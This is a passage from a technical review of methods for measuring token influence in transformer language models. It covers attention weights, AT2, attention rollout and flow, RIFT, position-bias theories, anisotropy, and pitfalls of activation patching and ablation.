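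The theorem does not cover attention, and the researchers did not show that real models meet its assumptions closely enough for the limit to be informative. Their measurements are consistent with it, though. Among 26 pairs of models that shared a tokenizer, those with more similar logits had more similar marginal influence (the rank correlation between the gap in logits and the agreement in influence was −0.88). Models with more similar logits also had more similar marginal attention, but only when they shared a tokenizer.

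Two further experiments suggest that the shared profile comes from learning to predict text. In the first, Maiorca and colleagues measured marginal influence in four Mamba models, which have no attention, and compared it with the average attention profile of the 67 models. The correlations were 0.42 to 0.47, nearly as high as the 0.50 for Qwen2.5-0.5B. In the second, they followed Pythia-410M through training. Its agreement with four models from other families stayed near zero until it predicted text better than a model that only counted pairs of adjacent tokens. The agreement then rose quickly and had nearly reached its final value of 0.84 after 8,000 of the 143,000 training steps. They tested only one training run, on 60 short passages.

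Attention weights from other models predict influence in a Mamba model, which has no attention weights. A correlation between attention and influence can therefore arise because both depend on which words are useful for prediction, so it does not prove that a particular weight caused a particular effect.

Maiorca and colleagues then tried to predict the average unweighted profile from five groups of word properties: position, surface form (such as length and capitalization), frequency, local predictability and grammatical role. They used 550 documents of English prose. Predictions from all five groups together had a correlation of 0.52 with the average profile, compared with 0.88 for a typical model's own profile. Grammatical role, which included part of speech and the number of words that depend on the word, was the best single group, followed by surface form, local predictability and frequency.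 Position had no predictive value, as expected after the correction for it.

Leaving out one group at a time gave slightly different results. The prediction worsened most without grammatical role or local predictability and changed little without surface form or frequency. Surface form probably predicts well alone because it overlaps with the other groups, since short words are often function words such as "of" and "the". Much of what the models share remains unexplained, perhaps because a word's importance depends on what the particular text is about.

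### Learning which heads to trust

Marginal attention counts every head according to the length of what it contributes. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, instead learn from interventions how much each head's weights reveal. Their method, AT2, scores a source s as

score(s) = Σ θₕ Aₕ(s), with the sum running over all heads in all layers

Aₕ(s) is the average attention that head h pays to s while the model generates a piece of text, and θₕ is a learned coefficient. To learn the coefficients, the researchers:

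1. had the model respond to 2,000 prompts;
2. removed a random half of the input tokens, on average, by masking attention to them in every layer, and repeated this 32 times per prompt;
3. measured how likely the model was to produce its original response each time;
4. adjusted the coefficients until the total score of the remaining tokens correlated as well as possible with that likelihood.

The coefficients then stay fixed for new texts. This is reasonable because Maiorca and colleagues also found that each head's share of a model's total marginal attention hardly changes between sets of documents (a correlation of 0.99).

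Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-3.5-mini and a reasoning model based on Qwen-7B. One test removed the five highest-scoring sources and measured how much less likely the response became. The other removed random sets of sources and checked whether the scores predicted the order of the resulting likelihoods. AT2 did better than both gradients and a plain average of attention on both tests. It roughly matched a method that removes sources many times for every new text, even on Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention did poorly. Coefficients learned from general instructions worked about as well as ones learned from the task.

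Training AT2 takes about 64,000 forward passes. After that, scoring a text takes less than half the time of one forward pass and about an eighth of the time of a backward pass, even if the attention weights have to be recomputed. Direct intervention with separate removals needed at least 32 forward passes per text for similar accuracy, so AT2 takes less total computation only after about 2,000 texts.

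The scores are still sums over individual tokens, so they miss interactions, such as two clues that can replace each other. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also point out that attention contributes to the whole predicted distribution. If a model gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, it probably attends to evidence for both, although only one appears in the response. AT2 also learns from changes in generated text, so a high score indicates influence on the response, not on the representations of other input tokens. One could fit the coefficients to changes in those representations instead, but existing tests don't show how well that would work.

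### Averages and single cells

The evidence in favour of attention mostly concerns averages. A column total in Qwen2.5-0.5B combines weights from 336 heads and up to 2,048 targets, so errors that vary between individual weights partly cancel. They can't cancel in a single weight. If one head gives "Maria" a higher weight than "said", the correlation of 0.635 is therefore no evidence that "she" draws more on "Maria".

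Averaging also doesn't remove errors that affect a whole column of the attention matrix. Attention overstates the influence of a source token with short value vectors on every target, and an early token ranks higher because it has more targets. A usable ranking needs value weighting, a correction for position, and separate treatment of sinks. It then works best for choosing which tokens to test by intervention. In a text of 500 tokens, testing only the top 50 would save about 90% of the forward passes but miss any influential token that attention ranks low.

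Attention weights are much less suitable for finding which tokens context influences most. In a standard softmax, each target token's weights add up to 1, so the total from other tokens is 1 minus the target's weight on itself. This total also leaves out the residual connection, which is why attention weights greatly overstated the context's share of influence in BERT.

A stable average can still be wrong for a particular purpose. Maiorca and colleagues used each head's share of attention to decide how many stored tokens it should keep when memory is limited. Shares measured while a model read a document were consistent across documents, but they performed worse than an existing method that sets the shares separately for each document. Shares measured while the model repeated the document from memory worked much better, because they reflected which tokens the model would need later.

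## Tracing influence through all the layers

If the representation of "she" already contains information about Maria, a one-layer map attributes that information to "she". Attributing it to "Maria" requires tracing it back through every layer to the original embeddings.

This problem appears as early as the second layer. In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) trained a six-layer model to read a sentence up to its verb and predict whether the verb should be singular or plural. The rank correlation between attention weights and the effect of blanking out each token was 0.69 in the first layer but ranged from −0.11 to 0.29 in the other five. Gradients and *DecompX* cover all the layers in one calculation, whereas Abnar and Zuidema looked for a way to combine attention weights that the model has already computed.

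### Attention rollout and attention flow

Their two methods treat the model as a network. Each token has one point per layer, and links connect a point to the points in the layer below that it can read. The weight of a link in layer l is

Aₗ(t, s) = ½ āₗ(t, s), plus ½ if t and s are the same token

Here āₗ(t, s) is the attention weight averaged over the layer's heads. The extra ½ represents the residual connection.

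Attention rollout multiplies the weights along each route from source to target, then adds up the products. This is the same as multiplying the layers' matrices:

rollout = A_L × … × A₂ × A₁

Attention flow treats each attention weight as the capacity of a pipe. The score is the most that could flow from source to target at once if no pipe exceeds its capacity and every point in between passes on all it receives.

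Suppose a two-layer, left-to-right model processes *Maria said she*, and the target is the representation of "she" after layer 2. "Maria" comes first, so it can attend only to itself, and its link to itself has a weight of 1. The other weights in this example are invented.

| Route to "she" | Weight in layer 1 | Weight in layer 2 | Product | Smaller weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From "Maria", staying there in layer 1 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.1 |
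| From "Maria" through "said" | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.12 | 0.3 |
| From "Maria", moving to "she" in layer 1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.1 |
| From "said", staying there in layer 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.3 |
| From "said", moving to "she" in layer 1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.1 |

In layer 2 alone, "said" has three times the weight of "Maria". Rollout reverses the order, with 0.28 for "Maria" and 0.24 for "said", because much of the information "she" receives from "said" came from "Maria". Flow gives 0.5 for "Maria" and 0.4 for "said". Each flow score is the sum of the smaller weight on each route from that token, since no two routes from the same token share a link here. Routes in deeper networks share links, so flow requires a maximum-flow algorithm. The rollout scores, including 0.48 for "she" itself, add up to 1, but flow scores have no fixed total.

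On the verb task, both methods agreed with interventions and gradients better than raw attention did.

| Score | Blanking out, layer 3 | Blanking out, layer 6 | Gradients, layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | −0.11 | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| Rollout | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| Flow | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.61 |

The improvement was much smaller in DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, on film reviews. The correlations with gradients in its last layer were 0.09 for attention weights, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) criticizes these tests for lacking a benchmark that assigns relevance independently of the model. That objection is fair when the scores are used to find relevant words, but it matters less when they are used to measure influence, since a model can draw heavily on an irrelevant word. A more practical obstacle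 to using flow is its computing time, which can grow with the fourth power of the text's length.

Abnar and Zuidema tested only bidirectional models. They warned that rollout and flow would favour the first tokens in left-to-right models, and recommended correcting for the number of tokens each position can attend to. Many later users skipped this correction.

### Why early tokens have more routes

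In a left-to-right model, a route can stay at its position or move to a later one, but it can't go back. A source d tokens before the target therefore has as many routes through L layers as there are ways to divide d steps among L layers:

number of routes = (d + L − 1)! ÷ ( d! (L − 1)! )

The number of routes from an earlier token is a binomial coefficient. With 28 layers, the previous token has 28 routes, since the single step can happen in any layer. Jin and colleagues calculate that a token 100 positions back has about 3 × 10²⁷ routes.

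They also calculated each score for the case where every link has the same weight c. Rollout would be c^L times the number of routes, so the token 100 positions back would score about 10²⁶ times as high as the previous token. Flow would be c(d + 1), which is about 50 times as high for the distant token as for the previous one. The strongest single route would have the same strength for every source.

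Real attention weights are not all equal. A token that can read 200 others divides its attention among them, so most links on long routes are weak. But flow is biased towards early tokens even when the weights are unequal. The flow from a source token to a target can't exceed the total weight of the last-layer links that enter the target from the source's position or later. Moving the source earlier adds links to this total, which raises the limit. In the instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, the flow equalled this limit, so an earlier token always outranked a later one, whatever the two tokens were.

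### Following the strongest route

RIFT, the method that Jin and colleagues propose, scores a source by its best route alone. It treats each link as an electrical resistor with resistance 1/A. Resistances in series add up, so the score is

RIFT(s) = 1 ÷ (smallest total of 1/A along any route from s to the target)

A shortest-path search finds this total for all the sources at once:

1. At the top layer, give the target a resistance of 0 and every other position an infinite resistance.
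2. Move down one layer. For each position, add the resistance of each upward link to the resistance already found at the point it leads to, and keep the smallest sum.
3. Repeat until the input embeddings, then take 1 divided by the resistance at each position.

In the example, the best route from "Maria" goes through "said" and has a resistance of 1/0.4 + 1/0.3 = 5.8. The best route from "said" has a resistance of 1/0.6 + 1/0.3 = 5.0. The scores are 0.17 for "Maria" and 0.20 for "said", so RIFT ranks "said" first. Rollout and flow ranked "Maria" first because it had three routes and "said" had two.

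A single weak link gives a route high resistance, because a weight of 0.01 adds 100, while staying at the same position adds between 1 and 2 per layer. The best route therefore tends to move between positions as few times as possible. In 94% to 100% of the prompts that Jin and colleagues tested, the best route from the token containing the answer to a question moved only once, directly to the final position. On artificial tasks, 87% of these jumps in the Qwen3 models happened in a single layer of each model (layer 20 of 28 in the two smaller models, and layer 25 of 36 in the larger one). The model may retrieve the answer in that layer, but the researchers did not check this by intervening there.

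### Testing the scores by replacing tokens

The tests used four models: three versions of Qwen3 with 1.7 or 4 billion parameters, and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Of the 576 prompts, 448 were artificial. In these, the model had to give the letter listed beside a word, do two lookups in a row, or choose the first of two conflicting entries. The other 128 prompts were questions with one-word answers about Wikipedia paragraphs, taken from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset.

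For each prompt, the researchers chose 12 source tokens and replaced each one twice, each time with a different random token of the same kind. They used the average size of the two effects on the answer as the label, which a good score should predict. On artificial tasks, they measured the effect as the change in the gap between two logits, and on SQuAD as the change in the answer's log-probability. They then computed the rank correlation between scores and labels within each prompt and averaged it over the prompts.

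The labels are also noisy. Across nine sets of 64 prompts, the effects of the first and second replacements had a correlation of only 0.59 to 0.71. RIFT's correlation was 0.52 to 0.68 with the averaged label and 0.48 to 0.63 with the effect of a single replacement. The single-replacement range is the fairer one to compare with 0.59 to 0.71.

| Task | Prompts | Agreement of two replacements | RIFT | Rollout | Flow | Closeness to the target |
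|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One lookup | 283 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.08 | −0.11 |
| Two lookups | 34 | 0.84 | 0.68 | −0.03 | −0.50 | 0.50 |
| First of two entries | 131 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.21 | −0.04 | 0.04 |
| SQuAD | 128 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.14 | −0.15 |

Rollout and flow mostly reflected position. Flow ranked the tokens in exact order from earliest to latest in 383 of the 384 Qwen3 prompts. Rollout's correlation with closeness to the target was between −0.91 and −0.54, so it also gave early tokens higher scores. The labels had almost no relation to position, with correlations between −0.19 and 0.12.

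The researchers originally expected effective resistance, which lets current spread over all the routes, to work well. When it failed on exploratory prompts, they turned to RIFT, which uses the strongest route. They then fixed the method, the comparisons and the criterion for success before computing any labels for the 576 new prompts. RIFT did better in all 27 planned comparisons, so its lead is unlikely to come from trying several scores and reporting the best.

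The exact resistance formula seems to matter less than using a single route. The widest path, which scores a route by its weakest link, tied with RIFT in four of the nine sets and trailed by 0.04 to 0.06 in the rest. Even the highest attention weight from the final position to the source in any layer came within 0.03 to 0.20 of RIFT. Weighting the links by the length of the value vectors didn't help.

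RIFT succeeds largely by separating the few tokens that matter to the answer from the many that don't. On artificial tasks, a score that only marked the relevant records correlated with the labels at 0.65 to 0.70, higher than RIFT did. Among the remaining tokens, RIFT's correlation was only 0.19 to 0.33, although the labels there were much noisier. RIFT did better on SQuAD, where it ranked the answer word first in 115 of 128 prompts. Its correlation with the labels there was still 0.42 to 0.44 when the answer word and the question's words were excluded.

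The tests were also limited to prompts of at most 307 tokens, models of at most 4 billion parameters, and single-token answers. They measured influence only on the last position, so they don't show whether RIFT can fill the other rows of an influence map. They also covered only the standard versions of rollout and flow, without the correction Abnar and Zuidema recommended.

RIFT is fast enough to use on every prompt. It scored all the tokens of a prompt in 0.9 to 3.4 milliseconds on one processor thread. By comparison, replacing every token of a SQuAD prompt once took 4.4 seconds with Qwen3-1.7B and 11.4 seconds with Llama. But RIFT requires the attention weights of every layer, which the fastest implementations of attention never store.

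### Theories of influence by position

Other researchers see the early-token advantage as a real property of transformers. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, studied networks with attention but no residual connections. They proved that as the number of layers grows, the rollout score of the first token approaches 1 for every target. In each layer, the softmax gives every readable token at least some weight ε. Material that reaches the first position can never leave it, because the first token reads only itself. The share of any later token j therefore shrinks at least as fast as

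(1 − (j − 1)ε)ᵗ, where t counts the layers

Many models also favour nearby tokens. One method, ALiBi, subtracts an amount m from the attention score for every token of distance. Wu and colleagues show that the rollout score of a source d tokens back is then roughly proportional to the number of routes times e^(−md). The number of routes grows with distance while e^(−md) shrinks, so the score peaks at a distance of about t/(eᵐ − 1), where t is one less than the number of layers. With 28 layers and m = 0.8, the peak is about 22 tokens back. It moves further back with more layers and closer with a larger m.

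Their theorem predicts that deep models should draw almost entirely on the first token, which trained models do not. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, attribute the gap to the residual connection. They replace the fixed ½ in rollout with a measured weight:

λ = ( |x_new| + |u| − |x_old| ) ÷ ( 2 |x_new| )

In this formula, x_old and x_new are the representations before and after the attention step, and u is the update that attention adds. Attention gets weight λ and the residual connection gets 1 − λ. If x_old has length 10 and u has length 2 and is perpendicular to it, λ is about 0.11. After 28 such layers, about 4% of the final token's original material would have stayed in place the whole time. With λ = ½, the figure would be about 4 billionths. A small λ therefore preserves the influence of recent tokens, and causal masking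 strengthens the influence of early ones. Together they can produce a U-shaped curve, with influence high at both ends of the text and low in the middle.

According to the theory, the first token takes over in an infinitely deep model if and only if the λ values of all the layers add up to infinity. Any constant λ above zero therefore leads to the same collapse that Wu and colleagues found, so a residual connection alone does not prevent it.

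Herasimchyk and colleagues tested their version of rollout on ten models with 3 to 176 billion parameters. For the models with ALiBi, they removed all information about content from the attention scores. The other models use rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, so removing content would have removed position too. For these, they used contribution scores similar to ALTI's, averaged over many texts. They then compared the predicted curves with each position's average influence on the predicted next token. They measured the gap as the average distance influence would have to move to turn one curve into the other, where 1 means moving all of it from one end of the text to the other.

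| Version of rollout | Gap to influence from gradients | Gap to influence from blanking out |
|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Residual weight of ½ | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Measured residual weight | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The gradient figures cover ten models on three collections of 256-token texts, and the blanking-out figures cover one collection. The researchers also tested the adjusted rollout by multiplying every attention update by 0.8 or 1.2 in six models. The influence of the first and last tenths of the text changed in the direction the rollout predicted in all 24 comparisons, although four changes were too small to distinguish from zero. The changes were usually smaller than predicted.

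Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, argues that the U-shape exists before training. In an untrained model, queries and keys are random, so each token spreads its attention almost evenly over the tokens it can read. For a long text and H layers without residual connections, the influence of a token at position x on the last token is

ρ(x) = ( ln(1/x) )^(H−1) ÷ (H − 1)!

Here x is a token's position, from 0 at the start of the text to 1 at the end, and the average of ρ is 1. With two layers, a token 1% of the way into the text has 4.6 times the average influence, a token in the middle has 0.69 times the average, and a token 90% of the way in has 0.11 times the average.

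Adding residual connections to this model produces a spike at the last token, so the right arm of Chowdhury's U is one token wide. The spike's size is (1 − α)^H if attention gets weight α in each of the H layers. With 24 layers, the spike holds 8% of all influence if α is 0.1, but only 0.000006% if α is 0.5. In an untrained Qwen2-0.5B, the sizes of the Jacobian blocks followed the predicted curve closely (rank correlation 0.99), with or without rotary position embeddings.

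Training changes the curve but does not flatten it. In the pretrained Qwen2-0.5B, the highest influence was about 1,000 times the lowest, compared with about 100 times before training. The last token's advantage had spread over the final 10% to 15% of the text. When Chowdhury joined 300-token excerpts from different documents, influence also peaked where one excerpt met the next in the trained model, but not in the untrained one. These peaks depend on content, so a theory based only on position can't predict them.

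The mathematics doesn't support Chowdhury's claim that the U-shape is inevitable in deep left-to-right transformers. Huan and Yuan (2026), in *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers*, show that causal masking can strengthen the influence of early tokens and residual connections can preserve an advantage for tokens at the end, but neither forces a U-shape. In a three-token counterexample from Herasimchyk and colleagues, the third token attends almost entirely to the second, and the second attends almost entirely to itself. At a moderate amount of mixing, the middle token has 84% of the influence on the last position, and the first has 2%.

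Training data may also matter. Wu et al. found that small attention-only networks failed to retrieve information from the middle of a sequence only when the training examples had placed the answers at both ends. Researchers are usually interested in U-shaped curves because of this kind of failure, known as "lost in the middle". Both Chowdhury and Herasimchyk et al. point out that their influence curves do not directly measure how well a model retrieves information.

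### Whether the findings conflict

A form of rollout closely matches measured influence in one set of experiments, where influence varies strongly with position, but predicts it poorly in the other, where influence hardly depends on position. Part of the conflict is only apparent, because the two teams tested different versions of rollout. Jin and colleagues used a residual weight of ½, which Herasimchyk and colleagues also found to be far off. Nobody has yet tested the version with measured weights on the RIFT prompts.

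The choice between gradients and interventions explains little. Herasimchyk and colleagues got nearly the same curve from gradients as from setting embeddings to zero, with an average gap of 0.06. In the RIFT experiments, switching to gradient labels helped rollout somewhat. Rollout then matched or beat RIFT on two of the seven artificial sets, but RIFT still led on most of the others.

The kind of intervention could matter more, but it is unlikely to be the main reason either. Setting an embedding to zero disturbs the model, perhaps more at some positions than at others. At the start of a text, for example, it may disrupt an attention sink. Replacing one letter with another mostly avoids this. However, gradients involve no such disturbance and produce almost the same curve.

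Which tokens are measured probably matters a great deal. Herasimchyk and colleagues measured every position, including the first and last tokens, where a U-shaped curve is highest. The 12 tokens selected from each RIFT prompt came from the records, the filler text or the Wikipedia paragraph, so none came from the question at the end and they would rarely have included the first tokens. In the artificial prompts, the relevant record could also appear almost anywhere, which weakens any link between position and influence.

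Averaging is another likely cause. Suppose a token at either end of a text has three times the influence of one in the middle, and being the answer multiplies a token's influence by ten. An answer in the middle would then have an influence of 10, compared with 3 for the first and last tokens, but a score based only on position would rank it last. But over many texts with answers spread evenly, the effect of content would average out, and the same score would match the average curve perfectly. Herasimchyk and colleagues averaged over about 1,000 texts before comparing curves, while Jin and colleagues compared tokens within each prompt.

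Both teams measured influence on the last position, but for different predictions. The next word of an ordinary web page often depends on the words just before it, while the answer to a lookup question depends on one record that may be far away. In *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026) moved a ten-word window through ordinary text one word at a time, so that each word occupied every position and the results didn't depend on which words occur where. They measured each position's importance for predicting the next word with a method related to integrated gradients. In the early layers of four models, the last two positions held 30% to 40% of the importance, compared with 20% if it were spread evenly. Scrambling the words hardly changed how importance was distributed across positions.

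Rahimi and colleagues also found that recent positions' share of the total score rose with depth, until the last position held almost all of it. The method scores the vector at each position in a given layer, and by the last layer only the final vector can affect the prediction. That vector can contain information from earlier words, so the rise doesn't show that those words lost their influence. The early layers are therefore better evidence of how a word's position affects its influence.

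The two sets of results are compatible if position determines the average curve while content determines which tokens stand out in a particular text. RIFT would then be better for ranking the tokens of one prompt, and the adjusted rollout would serve as a baseline for judging whether a token is unusually influential for its position. Testing this directly would require applying both scores to every token of the same prompts and comparing them with the effects of replacing each token, both within each prompt and on average.

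## Checking an influence map for errors

Suppose an influence map shows that "Maria" has almost no effect on "she". The model may not have used the name, the distance measure may have missed a real change, or another word may have provided the same information. High scores can be wrong too, for example when deleting a word changes the model's representations simply because the text no longer makes sense.

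### Narrow cones and very large coordinates

The representations in most language models point in similar directions. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) reports that the average cosine similarity between two random words in GPT-2 was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) reports averages of 0.86 to 0.99 for six newer models, including 0.99 for Qwen3-8B.

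A cosine distance means little without a baseline from the same layer. A distance of 0.005 is half the average distance between random tokens if that average is 0.01, but negligible if it is 0.4. *Analyzing Semantic Change through Lexical Replacements* (Periti, Cassotti and colleagues, 2024) builds such a baseline by replacing a random word in each of 3,864 sentences and averaging the distance between the old and new representations. It then divides its other scores by this average, layer by layer, which makes layers easier to compare but can't change the ranking of tokens within a layer.

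A few coordinates often account for most of the cone. Cosine similarity is a sum over coordinates, so one can calculate how much each contributes.

In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) found that three of the 768 coordinates supplied 97% of the average similarity in GPT-2's last layer. When they left one coordinate out of the calculation for BERT's layer 11, the new similarities explained only 5% of the variation in the old ones.

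A coordinate much larger than the others can hide a real change when vectors are compared by cosine distance. The vectors (100, 1, 0) and (100, 0, 1) have a cosine distance of 0.0001, but without the first coordinate the distance is 1. With Euclidean distance, a small relative change in the large coordinate can outweigh a complete change in the others. If only the large coordinate changes, from 100 to 110, the distance is 10, compared with 1.4 when the other two change from (1, 0) to (0, 1).

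Centring subtracts each coordinate's average over many tokens. Standardizing also divides by the coordinate's standard deviation:

zᵢ = (xᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ

Centring is enough when a large coordinate is nearly constant, but not when it varies widely, as in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet. Standardizing also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. Both runs need the same mean μ and standard deviation σ, or the correction itself will create differences between them. Timkey and van Schijndel found that standardizing generally worked best, but they judged it by agreement with people's ratings of word similarity. Standardizing also gives every coordinate equal weight, including any that the model hardly uses. In the BERT tests of Value Zeroing, a similar correction made little difference. A ranking that holds both with and without the correction is more convincing than one obtained only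 one way.

Removing the large coordinates from the model itself can ruin its predictions. Sun, Chen and colleagues (*Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, 2024) found values of up to about 2,600 in LLaMA2-7B, where the median was 0.2. They occurred in two fixed coordinates, on the first token and the first full stop or line break. Setting four of these values to zero raised perplexity from 5.47 to infinity, while setting them to their averages left it at 5.47. By contrast, Timkey and van Schijndel zeroed the dominant coordinates in GPT-2's last layer with almost no effect on predictions. The results are compatible because Sun and colleagues intervened in an early layer, where many later attention steps depended on the values.

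An intervention can also move a massive value to another token. *House of Cards* (2024) reports that in Mistral-7B the massive value is normally on the first full stop, but adding a start marker moves it to the marker. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces these values to a single coordinate in the input to one feed-forward step. If that coordinate is large enough (or small enough, in some models), the output contains massive values. A modest change to a text could therefore produce a huge change in one token's vector. Comparing the vector's length in the runs with and without the change would reveal this.

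Influence on predictions is also hard to compare across contexts, because the same change in a word's logit can change its probability by very different amounts. Adding 2 to the logit raises the probability from 0.2% to 1.5% in one context and from 30% to 76% in another. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) therefore prefer to measure the difference between two logits. They also recommend checking each logit separately, because a change that damages the model in general can shrink the difference too.

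### Changes that disturb the model

Activation patching copies internal vectors from one run into another to find which parts of a model matter for an answer. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared two ways to alter one of the runs. One adds random noise to the embeddings of key tokens, and the other replaces those tokens with similar ones, such as "the Eiffel Tower" with "the Colosseum". In GPT-2 XL, noise made the feed-forward steps around layer 16 look especially important for recalling facts, with a peak effect two to five times as high as with replacement.

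Noise also made a helpful attention head in GPT-2 small appear to worsen the model's predictions. In sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", the head detects that "John" occurs twice, which helps the model choose "Mary". With noise, its usual attention pattern largely disappeared, so the test no longer measured what the head does in normal text.

The same risk applies to changes in a source token:

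| Change | Main risk | Useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting the token | Later tokens shift position, and the text may stop making sense | Delete an unimportant token nearby |
| Masking it | Many left-to-right models have never seen a mask token | Mask random tokens |
| Replacing it with a similar token | The score covers only the difference between the two words | Use several replacements |
| Resampling (copying in a vector from another text) | The vector may contain information that doesn't fit this text | Use texts whose tokens line up |
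| Setting a vector to zero | The model may never produce such a vector itself | Use an average vector instead |

Replacing tokens with others is usually the best choice when natural alternatives exist, but what it measures depends on the alternatives. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of replacing "Angela Merkel" with "Joe Biden" before "is the leader of". This finds the parts of a model that distinguish the two leaders but misses those that respond to any political leader. To measure more of a name's influence, one also needs to replace it with words that aren't names.

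Resampling works badly when the texts differ in word order. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) gives the example of directions that put "make a left turn" before "walk forward one block" in one text and after it in the other. A vector copied between the same positions would then contain information about the wrong word.

Scores from different kinds of change are not directly comparable, even when none of the changes disturbs the model. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) places all such changes on one scale. Suppose an internal value is 5 for a true statement and 1 for a matching false one. Replacing the 5 with the midpoint, 3, removes the difference between the two cases. Replacing it with 1 reverses the difference, and replacing it with 0 goes further than a reversal. If the output responds in proportion to the size of the change, using 1 has twice the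 effect of using 3, and using 0 has 2.5 times the effect.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero an arbitrary value for this reason and repeats its main experiments using averages instead. Zero is less arbitrary in Value Zeroing, where it means the source token adds nothing to the attention update. The resulting update may still be unlike any the model normally produces.

### Words split into several tokens

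The effect of changing a word that spans several tokens can only be measured by changing all of them together, because the tokens may contain overlapping information. Suppose a tokenizer splits "unbelievable" into three tokens, each with an influence of 0.1 on some target. Their total influence is 0.3 and their average is 0.1, but changing all three together might give 0.15. The replacement word should have the same number of tokens, so that later positions don't shift.

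Splitting also affects words as targets. If one averages the vectors of a word's pieces before measuring distance, changes in different directions partly cancel, and long words look less affected by context. Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, derived the size of a closely related effect. For the averages of m and n unrelated vectors from the same narrow cone, the expected similarity is

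cos ≈ 1 ÷ √( (1 + ρ/m)(1 + ρ/n) )

Here ρ is the squared length of the vectors' individual parts divided by that of the part they share. If ρ is 0.5, two unrelated one-token words have a similarity of 0.67, and two unrelated three-token words have a similarity of 0.86. Mitra and Kumar reproduced this increase in similarity using random vectors and no model. Measuring the distance for each token and then averaging the distances keeps the individual parts from cancelling.

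### When either of two cues is enough

Removing one token at a time can make two cues look unimportant when either alone would be enough, as with "great" and "amusing" in the film-review example.

The table compares this case with two others. The output is 1 with both cues, A and B, and 0 with neither.

| Measurement | Either cue is enough | Both are necessary | Each adds half |
|---|---|---|---|
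| Fall after removing A alone | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Fall after removing both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rise after adding A to a text with neither | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Shapley value of A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Interaction | −1 | 1 | 0 |

A Shapley value is a token's average effect when one adds the tokens in every possible order. If either cue is enough, A raises the output by 1 when it comes first and by 0 when it comes second, which averages 0.5. Shapley values share out the whole effect, but here they are the same in all three cases. The interaction separates them:

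interaction = output with both − output with A only − output with B only + output with neither

A check that takes less compute is to start from a text in which both cues have been changed and restore them one at a time. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that this identifies both cues when either is enough to produce the effect, while removing cues one at a time identifies both when both are necessary. Using both procedures roughly doubles the number of runs.

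Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, notes that nobody had yet demonstrated strict redundancy of this kind between the components of a large language model. Their effects usually add up, so each remains at least partly visible. Redundant information in the text is a more familiar problem. *Cited but Unused* (2026) tested, on six models, whether removing passages could show if a claim came from the supplied text or from memory. Removing one passage at a time scored between 0.54 and 0.67, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. According to the study, this is because a model can often produce the same claim from another passage or from memory.

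Exact Shapley values require the output for every subset of tokens, which is impractical even for a short sentence. Estimating them from 100 random orders takes about 2,000 runs for 20 tokens, many of them on texts with most of the words missing. Testing every pair is feasible for a sentence but takes 124,750 runs for 500 tokens. Testing only pairs of the tokens that scored highest in single removals would miss two redundant cues, because neither would be among those tokens. Value-weighted attention is a better way to choose which tokens to pair, because a model can attend to both cues even when either one is enough.

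Some methods look for larger combinations. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress", where "fails" is positive only because "never" precedes it. Single-word scores don't capture this effect. SPEX assumes that only a few combinations matter, which lets it search up to about 1,000 inputs, compared with about 20 for earlier methods. It needs about 20,000 runs for 100 inputs. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) needs about a tenth as many because it uses the fact that important large combinations usually contain important smaller ones. Both methods explain a single output. The same runs could be used for a whole influence map, but the scores would have to be fitted separately for each target.

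### Later components that compensate

*The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that removing one attention layer made another contribute more. Heimersheim and Nanda put this compensation at about 70%, so a component that adds 10 to a logit would appear to add only 3 if measured by removing it. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found compensation across many later layers of different models, but it was noisy and varied in size.

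Ahmad and colleagues argue that a model can compensate for a lost signal without switching on a backup component, because a later unit may already subtract part of the signal in the normal run and stop when the signal disappears. They tested this on true and false statements in four models. Of 81 later units, 68 responded to the strength of the signal, 52 of them by opposing it, and the responses were approximately linear. They had selected the units for their links to words such as "true" and "false", so backup components could still exist elsewhere.

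If this account is right, the figure of 3 in the example correctly measures the component's total effect, because the component adds 10 and later units subtract 7. Comparing representations just after the component gives its direct effect, and comparing them at the end of the model gives the total.

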